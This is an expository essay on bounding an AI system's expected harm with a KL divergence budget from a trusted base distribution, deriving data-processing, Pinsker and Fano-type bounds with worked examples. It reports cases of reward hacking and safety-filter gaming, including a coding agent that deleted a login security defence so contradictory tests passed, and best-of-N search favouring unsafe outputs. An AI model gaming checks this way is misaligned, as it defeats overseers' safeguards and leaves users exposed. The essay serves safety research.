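# Bounding expected harm with a KL divergence budget: change-of-measure inequalities and their limits

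## A safe base distribution, an optimizer and a budget between them

A KL divergence budget limits how far a system's choices may depart from a reference distribution that people trust to avoid some kind of harm. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The budget is appealing in AI safety because change-of-measure inequalities bound a probability or an average under one distribution using quantities from another. If the reference distribution rarely produces a harmful output and the system stays within the budget, such an inequality limits how often the system can produce one. Whether that limit is low enough to be useful depends on the size of the budget and on how rare the harm is under the reference distribution.

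A KL budget addresses a problem with systems that search by generating candidate outputs, such as replies or programs, and favouring those with high reward. A checker rejects candidates that violate a safety specification, which precisely defines what is acceptable. But specifications leave things out, so an output can satisfy every written requirement and still do harm.

### Harmful outputs that pass the check

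*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the gap. A program must find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. Someone writes a formal specification that requires the returned position to hold that number, but forgets to require the leftmost one. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, the right answer is 1, counting from zero. The specification also accepts 3, so a verifier would certify a wrong program with a valid proof. Agarwal and colleagues asked language models to write specifications for 581 programming problems. The strongest model wrote one that passed all their tests for 77.8% of the problems, and the other frontier models did so for between 51.1% and 57.8%.

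A wrong list position is harmless, but *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a case with more at stake. A coding agent was working on a web application's login code, with a test that contradicted the task description. The task asked for a defence against session fixation, an attack in which the intruder plants a session identifier on the victim before login and uses it afterwards. The agent deleted the line that resets the identifier, which was the defence, and correctly reported that all tests passed.

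The specification is even harder to write for systems that act in open-ended settings. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for verifying AI systems against formal safety specifications but concede that "harm" is a vague predicate with disputed edge cases. Measurable proxies for harm may match human judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimizes against them.

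Search can make such outputs common. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a system that draws N outputs, discards those that a learned safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining output with the highest learned reward. In the paper's simulation, 39% of outputs are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The unsafe outputs that pass have a lower true reward than the safe ones (0.2 against 0.8), but the learned reward is five times noisier on them, so nearly all of the most extreme overestimates are for unsafe outputs. With the same filter, the share of returned outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws.

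On real language models the effect was milder and did not always go the same way. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each of 714 adversarial prompts from a small open model, filtered them with Meta's Llama Guard 3, and judged safety with a separate classifier. When the Beaver reward model ranked the survivors, the unsafe share rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. When the Skywork reward model ranked the same candidates, the share fell to 6.8%. Only unsafe candidates survived the filter in 1.6% of cases under both, so the difference came from how often an unsafe response outscored a safe one. More search therefore raises the rate of harm when the reward model gives higher scores to the harmful survivors, and a developer who cannot recognise those survivors cannot easily tell in advance whether it will.

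### The base distribution and the distance from it

One proposed remedy leaves the checker as it is and restrains the optimizer. The system may search for high reward, but it must stay close to a base distribution that rarely produces the harmful outputs. This base could be the recorded behaviour of people, a pretrained language model, or a sampler that engineers have vetted. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) state this principle in the title of their paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They require only that the base avoid the particular outcomes the designers want to prevent, even if it is flawed in other respects.

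Some notation makes this exact. P is the base distribution, which assigns a probability P(y) to every possible output y. Q is the selected distribution, the distribution of the outputs that the system produces after its optimizing. The harmful event H is the set of outputs that count as harmful, with probability p under P (the base rate) and q under Q. Where some harms are worse than others, a harm score h gives each output a number for how bad it is, and expected harm is the average of h. The likelihood ratio of an output is Q(y)/P(y), how many times more probable the output is under Q than under P. The KL divergence of Q from P is then the average, under Q, of the logarithm of that ratio:

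KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · log( Q(y) / P(y) ), summing over all outputs y.

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural and in bits when it is base 2; one bit is 0.693 nats. A KL budget K, here always in nats, requires KL(Q‖P) to be at most K. The divergence is zero when Q and P are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a help-desk system can send only four replies, and that its optimizer has learned that customers rate cheerful and detailed replies highly.

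| Reply | P | Q | Q/P | Q · log(Q/P) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: curt and correct | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.1733 | 0 |
| B: polite and correct | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: cheerful, overstates the product | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.2773 | 1 |
| D: includes another customer's address | 0.01 | 0.06 | 6 | 0.1075 | 100 |

The fifth column adds up to 0.2115, so KL(Q‖P) is about 0.21 nats, or 0.31 bits. If H contains only reply D, then p is 0.01 and q is 0.06. Expected harm, computed from the harm scores, rises from 1.2 under P to 6.4 under Q. A divergence that looks small can therefore allow a sixfold rise in the probability of the most harmful reply, because KL is an average weighted by how often Q produces each reply, and Q produces D only 6% of the time.

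KL(Q‖P) can be read as a measure of evidence, an interpretation Cohen and colleagues also give. For an observer trying to tell whether P or Q is generating the replies, it is the average evidence per reply, measured by the log-likelihood ratio, when the source is Q. At 0.21 nats, a single reply is very weak evidence. Ten independent replies provide 2.1 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of Q. A tight budget therefore makes the system's behaviour hard to distinguish from the base's over a short record.

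The order of the two distributions matters. KL(Q‖P) averages over what the system does, so it is large when the system often produces something that the base almost never would. KL(P‖Q) averages over what the base does, so it is large when the system stops producing things that the base often does. If the base commits a harm once in a million outputs and the system commits it half the time, and outputs are sorted only into harmful and harmless, KL(Q‖P) is 6.2 nats and KL(P‖Q) is 0.69. If the base rate is one in a billion, KL(Q‖P) rises to 9.7 and KL(P‖Q) stays at 0.69. For a safety budget, the designer wants the quantity that keeps growing as the base rate falls, and Cohen and colleagues give this reason for penalizing KL in the direction from proposed policy to base policy.

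The same choice of direction rules out some outputs altogether. If Q gives any probability to an output that has probability zero under P, the likelihood ratio is infinite and so is KL(Q‖P). A system with a finite budget can therefore never produce an output that is impossible under the base distribution, although it can drop outputs that the base allows. This protection is limited in practice because a language model normally gives every string some positive probability. Sampling rules that cut off the unlikely tail do create exact zeros, but nothing ensures that those zeros fall on the harmful outputs.

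### Two ways in which an optimizer produces Q

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) names best-of-n sampling as one of the two most common approaches for adjusting a language model towards human preferences. It needs no training. The system draws n independent outputs from P, scores each with the reward r, and returns the one with the highest score. Q is the distribution of the returned output, and it moves further from P as n grows.

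In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) calculate how far best-of-n moves from the base distribution. In their simplest case, there are two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws come up worse, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. At n = 4 the better output has probability 15/16, and the divergence from the base is 0.46 nats. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because at most Q produces the better output every time. Earlier papers had treated the formula log n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. At n = 4 the formula gives 0.64, and at n = 1,000 it gives 5.9, while the actual divergence is 0.69. The formula is close when every output is improbable, as with long texts, and n is not too large.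 Best-of-n also keeps every likelihood ratio at or below n, which is a much stronger restriction than a limit on the average log ratio.

The other approach is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which training changes the model itself. The training algorithm adjusts Q to make

(average of r under Q) − β · KL(Q‖P)

as large as possible, where β is the weight of the penalty. The exact optimum has a known form, the exponentially tilted distribution, which is P reweighted by exp(r/β) and normalized, though training need not reach it. A penalty is different from a budget. It puts a price on divergence and lets the optimizer decide how much to buy, so the same β yields a larger KL if someone doubles the scale of the rewards. To claim a budget K, a developer who trains with a penalty has to measure or bound the KL that results.

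Both procedures have a parameter, n or β, that changes reward and divergence together. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied what happens to the true reward, the quality people actually want, as the system optimizes a learned proxy for it. Under fairly general conditions, which best-of-n meets, the true reward has at most one turning point as the parameter increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise to a peak and then fall while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep increasing. In the last case, a KL cap in the right place would stop the search near the peak, but the cap gives no information about where the peak is.

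### The question and its four premises

We want to know how large q can be given the base rate p and the budget K, and how large expected harm can be under Q given K and how h behaves under P. Both are worst cases over every Q within the budget, which is appropriate when nobody can predict which flaws the optimizer will find. In the help-desk example, the leaked address had a probability of 6% under Q, but a different Q with the same KL divergence of 0.21 nats could have made it more likely.

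Any answer rests on four premises, and each can fail while the mathematics stays correct.

1. The harm rate under P is a known quantity. The inequalities take p as an input and have no means of checking it. Developers usually estimate it from samples, and where P is a model trained to imitate trusted people, its own harm rate may differ from theirs, which is the main worry of Cohen and colleagues.

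2. The budget really holds for the system that runs. Beirami and colleagues, like many others, also define a KL averaged over prompts, and an average can hide a great deal: 0.1 nats over a thousand prompts is compatible with 100 nats on one of them and zero on the rest. The unit of counting matters as well, because a limit on each reply allows a larger total with every further reply. Cohen and colleagues count the divergence over an agent's whole lifetime.

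3. The world responds to an output in the same way whoever chose it. P and Q are distributions over outputs, but harm mostly happens afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues mention self-driving cars with a good test record, whose safety estimate could lapse if human drivers became more aggressive around them once they were used to them. The same manoeuvre would then have a different harm rate.

4. "Harmful" has a definition, and the same one under P and Q. It need not be a definition that anyone can write down as a program, which is the attraction of the method compared with a better checker: H can be whatever careful people would judge harmful, provided that somebody can estimate how often P produces it. Often the estimate comes from an automatic stand-in. Wachi and colleagues used a classifier's labels and declined to treat them as ground truth. If the labels miss a kind of harm, the measured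 p comes out too low, and so does any ceiling on q that someone computes from it.

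## From a budget on outputs to a budget on consequences

In the help-desk example, a leaked address causes harm only if someone misuses it. The data-processing inequality extends a budget on outputs to such consequences. If the same random process turns outputs into outcomes under P and under Q, the KL divergence between the two distributions of outcomes is at most the KL divergence between the two distributions of outputs.

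This is plausible if we interpret KL as evidence about whether P or Q produced the output. The consequences carry only partial information about the output, so an observer who sees only the consequences cannot, on average, get more evidence than one who sees the output itself.

### The proof

Let W(z|y) be the probability that output y leads to outcome z. The outcomes then have the distributions

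P_out(z) = Σ P(y) · W(z|y) and Q_out(z) = Σ Q(y) · W(z|y), summing over all outputs y.

An output y and its outcome z form a pair with probability Q(y) · W(z|y) under Q and P(y) · W(z|y) under P. W cancels in the ratio of these probabilities, leaving Q(y)/P(y). The KL divergence between the two distributions of pairs therefore equals KL(Q‖P).

The pair also factors in the opposite order, with the outcome first. Let Q(y|z) be the probability under Q that the output was y, given that the outcome was z, and define P(y|z) in the same way. The log-likelihood ratio of the pair is then log(Q_out(z)/P_out(z)) + log(Q(y|z)/P(y|z)). Averaging under Q gives

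KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q_out‖P_out) + the average, over outcomes z under Q, of KL(Q(·|z)‖P(·|z)).

A KL divergence is never negative, so the last term is at least zero and KL(Q_out‖P_out) is at most KL(Q‖P), which proves the inequality. The last term measures the evidence about the source that remains in the output once the outcome is known.

Suppose that a customer who reads the overstated reply C loses money 5% of the time, that half of leaked addresses lead to a loss, and that replies A and B never do. The probability of a loss is then 1.5% under P and 5% under Q. The divergence between these two loss/no-loss distributions is 0.026 nats, compared with 0.21 nats between the distributions of replies.

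### Harm in the world without a model of the world

The proof never uses the values of W. The company in the example needs only the KL budget and the loss rate under the base system, which its own records may supply. It does not need the 5%, the 50%, or a list of the replies that can cause losses. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach to verification relies on a mathematical model of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A KL budget relies instead on the base system's track record, which must include harms that take years to appear, because the inequality covers a delayed harm only if p does.

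Most safety questions concern one event, so the outcome can shrink to a yes or a no: did it fall in H or not? This is another fixed process, and the inequality applies again. With p and q now standing for the probability of a harmful outcome under P and Q,

d(q‖p) ≤ KL(Q‖P) ≤ K,

where d(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)) is the binary KL. Solving this for q gives the largest probability that the harm can reach.

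*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on keeping reasoning models safe during further training, gives the terms lost by reducing the outputs to two outcomes. The full divergence equals the binary KL, plus q times the KL divergence between Q and P within the event, plus (1−q) times the KL divergence between them outside it. For the event "reply D" in the help-desk example, the three parts are 0.059, 0 and 0.153 nats. Nearly three quarters of the divergence therefore came from making replies more cheerful, which did not make the leak more likely. An optimizer that kept the other replies in the same proportions to each other and used all 0.21 nats on D could have raised D's probability to about 12.6% instead of 6%.

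The inequality limits desirable events as much as harmful ones. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), the event is a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A model that raises its success rate from α to at least η must move at least d(η‖α) nats from its reference model. The paper uses this to argue that training on answers found by heavy sampling pushes a model far from its reference. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives the minimum divergence needed to raise an event's probability from p to 50% as ½ log(1/(4p(1−p))). Raising it from 1% to 50% therefore takes at least 1.6 nats. A smaller budget prevents that increase whether the event is leaking an address or solving a hard problem.

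### When the world responds to the policy

W cancels in the proof because the process is assumed to be the same under P and Q. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies settings where the process can differ. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money depending on its forecast of the player's choice. In the paper's formal model, the next state and the reward depend on the state, the action and the agent's whole policy.

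Their main example, which Dalrymple and colleagues also raise, is how human drivers react to self-driving cars. An experiment that switched a car at random between careful and aggressive driving, without other drivers knowing which, would probably favour careful driving. But some of that safety benefit disappears once people know the cars are careful and cut them off. Bell and colleagues cite reports that this already happens. The same difficulty arises with recommendation systems, where a user may avoid a cat video for fear of then being shown nothing else.

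Even a budget of zero does not guarantee the human rate of harm if other people react differently to the system. Suppose a car merges exactly as careful human drivers do, so that Q equals P, and that one such merge in 100,000 ends in a collision. The data-processing inequality would imply the same rate for the car if other drivers treated it like a human-driven one. If they instead recognise the car and squeeze in front of it, the rate might be one in 50,000, although the car still drives exactly as the humans do.

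The proof shows what to add when the process changes. Write W_P and W_Q for the two versions. They no longer cancel, and the bound becomes

KL(Q_out‖P_out) ≤ K + the average, over outputs y under Q, of KL(W_Q(·|y)‖W_P(·|y)).

The extra term measures the world's reaction. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) let the environment's response to every state and action differ from the training simulator's by up to ε nats, and train a policy to perform well against the worst response within that limit. If such a limit held for the reaction to an output, the budget on consequences would be K + ε. But the designer chooses ε, and even a very small ε can multiply the rate of a rare harm. In the merging example, with only "collision" and "no collision" as outcomes, the reaction that doubled the collision rate is only 0.000004 nats. No survey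 of drivers could establish that the true reaction is smaller than that.

A better repair works when people react only to what they have seen the system do. Suppose they have watched 99 of its earlier outputs and respond to the hundredth in light of the others. The 100 outputs then count as one large output, which a single fixed process turns into an outcome. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* cites the standard fact that n independent draws have n times the KL divergence of one, so the inequality holds with a budget of 100K. The base rate must come from a world in which people have watched 99 outputs of P. The repair does not help when people react to a label on the car or a news story, because neither is part of the output.

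How much this matters depends on the application. Bell and colleagues expect most real settings to be only partly Newcomblike, since most of a car's surroundings respond to what the car does and not to its policy. Reactions can also reduce harm, for instance when people check a machine's advice more carefully than a colleague's. But a developer who relies on the inequality needs some reason beyond the KL budget to believe that the reaction is harmless.

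### Many copies at once

Copies of the same system are part of each other's environment. Bell and colleagues include games against an opponent that follows the same policy, and harm that requires several copies to act together has the same structure.

Suppose ten copies of a trading program must each decide, at the same moment, whether to sell. Under P, each copy sells independently with probability ½, and the market crashes only if all ten sell, which has probability 1/1,024. Under Q, every copy always sells, so each has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from P. If an analyst puts 0.69 nats and a base rate of 1/1,024 into the two-outcome inequality, it gives a crash probability of at most about 16%, but the crash is certain under Q. The bound fails because the process that turns one copy's decision into an outcome includes the other nine copies, whose behaviour has also changed. The analyst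 should instead treat the ten decisions as one output, with a divergence of log 1,024, or 6.9 nats, which is exactly the minimum needed to make a 1-in-1,024 event certain.

Adding up the budgets of the copies works only when the copies act independently under Q. Suppose that all ten follow a single coin toss. Each copy still sells half the time, so each on its own has a KL divergence of zero from the base, but the probability of a crash is 50% and the joint divergence is 6.2 nats. The lecture notes *Kullback-Leibler Divergence* give the general rule that when the parts are independent under the reference distribution, the joint divergence is at least the sum of the separate ones, with equality only if the parts are also independent under the other distribution. Limiting what the copies do together therefore requires a limit on their joint behaviour, not just on each copy.

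### The chain rule

Even a single reply is a sequence of choices. A language model picks one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-likelihood ratio of the reply is the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of its tokens. Averaging under Q gives the chain rule:

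KL(Q‖P) is the sum over positions t of KL(Q(next token | text so far)‖P(next token | text so far)), with each term averaged over opening texts written by Q.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove the rule in this form in *Sparse but Critical*. They pad shorter replies by repeating the end marker, which adds nothing to the sum. The rule also covers agents that alternate between acting and receiving observations. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) writes the divergence between two agents' full records as the expected sum of the log-ratios of their action probabilities, up to a stopping time. The observation probabilities cancel because both agents face the same environment, an assumption that fails in Newcomblike settings.

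The chain rule averages the per-token divergence over opening texts drawn from Q, so a developer who measures it on text written by the base model can get too small a total. Suppose that the base model opens a reply with a certain phrase once in 1,000 times, that Q always opens with it, and that the two diverge by a further 8 nats after the phrase and nowhere else. The opening contributes 6.9 nats, so the true total is 14.9. On text from the base model, only one reply in 1,000 would include the later 8 nats, so the measured total would be 6.9.

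### Why the whole episode counts

Developers often report or penalize KL per token, and the figures look small. At 0.01 nats per token, a reply of 1,000 tokens has a KL divergence of 10 nats. The harm bound uses the 10-nat total because H is a set of whole replies. For example, a program with a hidden flaw may consist of hundreds of ordinary tokens that are harmful only in combination.

Ten nats is log 22,026, so a budget of 10 allows an optimizer to raise to certainty a harm that the base model commits once in 22,026 replies. Putting the per-token figure of 0.01 into the two-outcome inequality with the same base rate gives a ceiling of about 0.3%. That ceiling is correct for an event that depends on a single token, but it is too low by a factor of more than 300 for an event that depends on the whole reply.

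Under a per-token limit, the total divergence allowed also grows with the length of the output. A reply twice as long may diverge by 20 nats, and an agent that writes a million tokens over its deployment may diverge by 10,000. If each reply starts afresh and does its harm separately, the developer can limit the total divergence of each reply and add up the resulting bounds on the probability of harm. If an agent can prepare a harm over many steps, a single limit has to cover all of them. Cohen and colleagues urge practitioners to think in terms of total divergence, after experiments in which agents used most of an episode's budget in the first few replies.

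A per-token average also doesn't show where the divergence occurs, and training spreads it unevenly. Meng and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with two versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They had the trained models solve competition mathematics problems and compared the next-token distributions at every position. The distributions barely differed at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under the other. The differences were largest near the start of a solution and rose slightly again towards the end.

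Those few positions had a large effect on accuracy. When the more conservative of the two trained models chose about 38 tokens in each solution, fewer than 4%, and the base model wrote the rest, accuracy rose from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's own level. The evidence concerns mathematics, not harm. It also does not show how many nats of KL divergence the important tokens contributed, because the measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed 0.69 nats at any position. Still, it shows that a system can change what a reply achieves while leaving nearly all of its token choices alone.

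The paper also shows how to turn a per-token limit into a guarantee for the whole reply. The trained model generates each token unless its next-token distribution diverges from the base model's by more than ε nats, in which case the base model generates it. By the chain rule, the whole reply's divergence from the base is then at most ε times the expected number of tokens the trained model generates. With ε at 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, this gives 10 nats again, but now as an upper bound that the procedure guarantees.

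Handing tokens back to the base model in this way can greatly reduce accuracy. Meng and colleagues did so using a Jensen–Shannon threshold, and changing about 29 tokens per solution lowered accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%. That is roughly the base model's accuracy, so at that setting the rule removed the gain from training. The substituted tokens mostly looked reasonable.

### Budgets averaged over prompts

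The same caution applies to a KL figure averaged over prompts. Suppose the average is 0.1 nats, with no divergence on 99% of prompts and 10 nats on each of the remaining 1%. 1% is the largest share that can have 10 nats or more without the average exceeding 0.1. Suppose also that harm is possible only on those prompts, where the base commits it once in 22,026 replies and the selected system commits it every time.

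The correct way to use the average is to apply the chain rule to the prompt and reply as a pair. The divergence between the distributions of pairs is then the average over prompts, 0.1 nats, because the prompts have the same distribution under P and Q and add nothing. The base rate must also be the rate over all traffic, which is 1% of 1/22,026, or about one in 2.2 million.

| Use of the inequality | Base rate | Budget in nats | Ceiling on q | True q |
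|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average budget applied to a dangerous prompt (invalid) | 1 in 22,026 | 0.1 | 2% | 100% |
| Prompt and reply taken jointly | 1 in 2.2 million | 0.1 | 1.1% | 1% |
| Dangerous prompt with its own budget | 1 in 22,026 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

The joint bound is valid and, in this case, nearly exact, but it limits the rate of harm only over the traffic used to compute the average. If people who want the harmful reply learn which prompts produce it and send only those, the rate rises from 1% to 100% with no change to the model. *ThinkSafe* has the same limitation and notes that its analysis does not establish that safety carries over to a different distribution of prompts.

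Protecting against such users requires a separate budget for each prompt. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) bounds the probability of a harmful response to each prompt using the KL divergence between the trained model and a reference model on that prompt. The paper then bounds the KL term using the expected training loss, which is an average and can be low even when the loss on a few prompts is high. The loss also weights the KL penalty by how unsafe an automatic guardrail rates each stretch of text. To recover the KL, the proof divides by the smallest of these weights, so a single stretch rated 99% safe makes the resulting bound 100 times looser.

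Cohen and colleagues constrain the maximum KL divergence over everything the agent might observe, rather than an average over inputs. A prompt is one such observation, so the budget holds whatever a user types. A harm bound for each prompt still requires the base model's rate of harm on that prompt. In the example, the base model's rate on the dangerous prompts is 100 times its overall rate, and a developer testing on ordinary traffic would need about 2.2 million conversations to expect a single harmful reply.

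## The largest probability a harmful event can reach

The data-processing inequality requires the harm rate q to satisfy d(q‖p) ≤ K, where d(q‖p) is the binary KL, p is the base rate and K is the budget. The ceiling on harm is the largest such q. For fixed p, the slope of d(q‖p) in q is log(q/(1−q)) − log(p/(1−p)), the log-odds of harm under Q minus the log-odds under P. The slope is positive when q > p, so d(q‖p) increases from zero at q = p to log(1/p) at q = 1. If K < log(1/p), the ceiling is the only q between p and 1 at which d(q‖p) = K.

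No simple formula gives this point, but a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. For p = 0.01 and K = 0.1, the binary KL is 0.041 at q = 0.05, which is within the budget, and 0.144 at q = 0.10, which is over it. The ceiling is between 0.05 and 0.10, and a few more halvings put it at 0.081. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same search for a related problem, in which q is a frequency measured on samples and p is the unknown.

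If K is log(1/p) or more, the ceiling is 1 and the budget does not limit the harm. For a base rate of 1%, this happens at 4.6 nats. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) finds the same threshold when training an agent for the worst environment within δ nats of a nominal one. Once δ reaches log(1/p) for the least likely transition in the nominal environment, the worst environment can make any possible transition certain, so the agent has to plan for the worst possible path.

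### Why no better bound exists

To show that the ceiling is exact, we need a selected distribution that reaches it without exceeding the budget. Choose any q between p and the ceiling. With probability q, the system draws an output from P restricted to H, which means that it samples from P and keeps only harmful outputs. With probability 1−q, it draws from P restricted to everything else. In terms of P,

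Q(y) = (q/p) · P(y) for outputs in H, and Q(y) = ((1−q)/(1−p)) · P(y) for all others.

The likelihood ratio takes only two values, q/p with probability q and (1−q)/(1−p) with probability 1−q. Its average logarithm under Q is therefore

KL(Q‖P) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)) = d(q‖p).

So every harm rate up to the ceiling is achieved by some Q within the budget, and knowing only p and K is not enough to prove a lower ceiling.

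In the help-desk example, this Q uses the whole budget of 0.21 nats to make the reply that leaks the address 12.6 times as likely. It multiplies the probability of every other reply by 0.88.

An optimizer produces this worst case if its reward has one value for all harmful outputs and a lower value for all harmless ones. Few developers would choose such a reward on purpose, but a learned reward model can overrate one kind of harmful output. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, for example, the filter's mistakes received the largest overestimates. The ceiling covers that possibility because it holds for any reward.

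A tighter bound needs further information, such as how outputs cause harm. In the earlier example of financial losses, the loss rate under P was 1.5%. If a company knows only that rate and the budget of 0.21 nats, the lowest ceiling it can put on the loss rate is 14.6%. If it also knows that even a leaked address causes a loss only half the time, it can lower the ceiling to about 7.3%.

### Harm scores between 0 and 1

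The same ceiling applies to the average harm score if every score lies between 0 and 1. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, prove this by turning the score into an event. For each output, they draw a random number uniformly between 0 and 1 and count the output as harmful if the number is at most its score. An output with a score of 0.3 then counts as harmful 30% of the time, so the probability of the event equals the average score. The random number has the same distribution under P and Q, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence.

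The help-desk scores run from 0 to 100, so the company divides them by 100. Expected harm under P is then 0.012, and with the budget of 0.21 nats the ceiling is 0.135. On the original scale, the ceiling is 13.5, and the actual Q had an expected harm of 6.4. If the worst possible score is very large, dividing by it makes the average under P tiny, but the ceiling can still be very large on the original scale. Harm scores with no upper limit need the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

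### Simpler formulas

The exact ceiling is easy to compute but hard to reason about, because it does not show how q depends on p and K. Several simpler formulas do, but they are looser. Two of them follow from the curvature (second derivative in q) of d(q‖p), which is 1/(q(1−q)).

**Pinsker's inequality.** The product q(1−q) is never more than ¼, so the curvature is never less than 4. A function that starts at q = p with value zero and slope zero, and has a curvature of at least 4, is at least 2(q−p)². Setting this to at most K gives

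q ≤ p + √(K/2).

The inequality is named after Mark Pinsker, who proved it with a worse constant. It is usually stated for the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under P and Q. The bound above holds for every event, including the one with the largest difference, so the total variation distance is at most √(K/2).

**The variance-sensitive form.** Between p and q, the curvature is at least 1/q, because u(1−u) ≤ u ≤ q for every u in that range. It follows that d(q‖p) is at least (q−p)²/(2q), so (q−p)² ≤ 2qK. Solving this quadratic inequality for q gives

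q ≤ p + K + √(2pK + K²).

When K is much smaller than p, the increase in q is about √(2pK). For rare events, the p in this formula is close to p(1−p), the variance of a yes/no variable with probability p. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* calls inequalities of this kind "refined Pinsker".

**The logarithmic form.** Writing out the binary KL gives

d(q‖p) = q log(1/p) + (1−q) log(1/(1−p)) + q log q + (1−q) log(1−q).

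The second term is never negative, and the last two together are never below −log 2. So K ≥ q log(1/p) − log 2, and therefore

q ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/p).

Gerchinovitz and colleagues describe this bound as folklore. Statisticians use it mainly for Fano's inequality, which limits how often any method can pick the right hypothesis from a list. Here the event is a correct answer, and the bound shows that a method with too little evidence must often fail.

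The same paper gives two improvements. The first replaces log 2 by log(2−p), which is the most that the last three terms of the expansion can subtract. This makes little difference for rare events, but it matters when p is ½. There the original form gives a ceiling above 1 for any positive budget, while the improved one gives 0.73 for K = 0.1, close to the exact 0.72. The other improvement, due to Ordentlich and Weinberger, sharpens Pinsker's inequality for events with p below about 0.135:

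q ≤ p + √(K / log(1/p)).

### The formulas compared at a base rate of 1%

The table gives the ceiling on q for p = 0.01 and four budgets. A bound of 1 or more is vacuous, since every probability satisfies it.

| K (nats) | Exact | Pinsker | Variance-sensitive | Logarithmic | Pinsker with log(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.153 | 0.057 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.234 | 0.220 | 0.172 | 0.157 |
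| 1 | 0.357 | 0.717 | 2.02 (vacuous) | 0.368 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.768 | 1.23 (vacuous) | 6.02 (vacuous) | 0.802 | 0.817 |

Even a small budget allows a large rise in the harm rate. In the exact column, the rate can rise 2.7-fold with a budget of 0.01 nats, eightfold with 0.1 nats, and nearly 36-fold with 1 nat.

The variance-sensitive form is the best of the simple formulas when the budget K is no larger than the base rate p, as in the first row. It gets worse once K is well above p, because it approaches 2K while the exact ceiling grows more slowly. It is tighter than Pinsker's inequality when Pinsker's ceiling is below ¼ and looser when that ceiling is above ¼, because the two proofs use curvatures of 1/q and 4, which are equal at q = ¼.

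The logarithmic form is nearly useless for small budgets. Even with K = 0, when Q must equal P, it allows a harm rate of 15% where the true rate is 1%. For budgets of a few nats, however, it is very close to the exact ceiling. The version with log(2−p) is exact when the ceiling is 1/(2−p), which is about 50% here and corresponds to a budget of 1.63 nats. The log 2 in the formula is the entropy of a fair coin toss, so the bound is tightest when harm is about as likely as not under Q. It becomes vacuous at 3.9 nats, where it reaches 100% but the exact ceiling is 91%.

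Making an event of probability p certain requires a KL divergence of log(1/p) nats, and making it happen a fraction q of the time requires roughly q times as much. The largest probability a rare event can reach is therefore roughly the KL budget divided by log(1/p). Because log(1/p) grows slowly as p falls, the guarantee is weak for one-in-a-million events.

For a developer who wants a numerical bound, the exact ceiling is the better choice, and computing it takes only a few lines of code. The simple formulas are more useful in longer proofs, where K may be an average over many situations or the result of an earlier inequality.

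### Where Pinsker's inequality loses

Pinsker's inequality bounds the increase in any event's probability by √(K/2). With K = 0.1 the bound is 0.224, whether the base rate p is 50%, 1% or one in a million. The largest possible increase depends heavily on p, because the curvature of the binary KL at q = p is 1/(p(1−p)), which is 4 when p = ½ and about 101 when p = 1%. Pinsker's proof uses 4 for every p.

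Pinsker's inequality is therefore close to exact for events with probability near 0.5. At p = 0.5 and K = 0.1, it gives a ceiling of 0.724, and the exact value is 0.720. At p = 0.01 and a very small budget, the increase it allows is about five times the true one, because the ratio of the two approaches 1/(2√(p(1−p))) as K shrinks. Larger budgets reduce this ratio, but at 2 nats √(K/2) reaches 1 and the inequality is vacuous for every p. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality replaces √(K/2) with √(1−e^(−K)), which never reaches 1. This term does not depend on p either, and for p = 0.01 and K = 3 the inequality gives a ceiling of about 0.98, where the exact value is 0.77.

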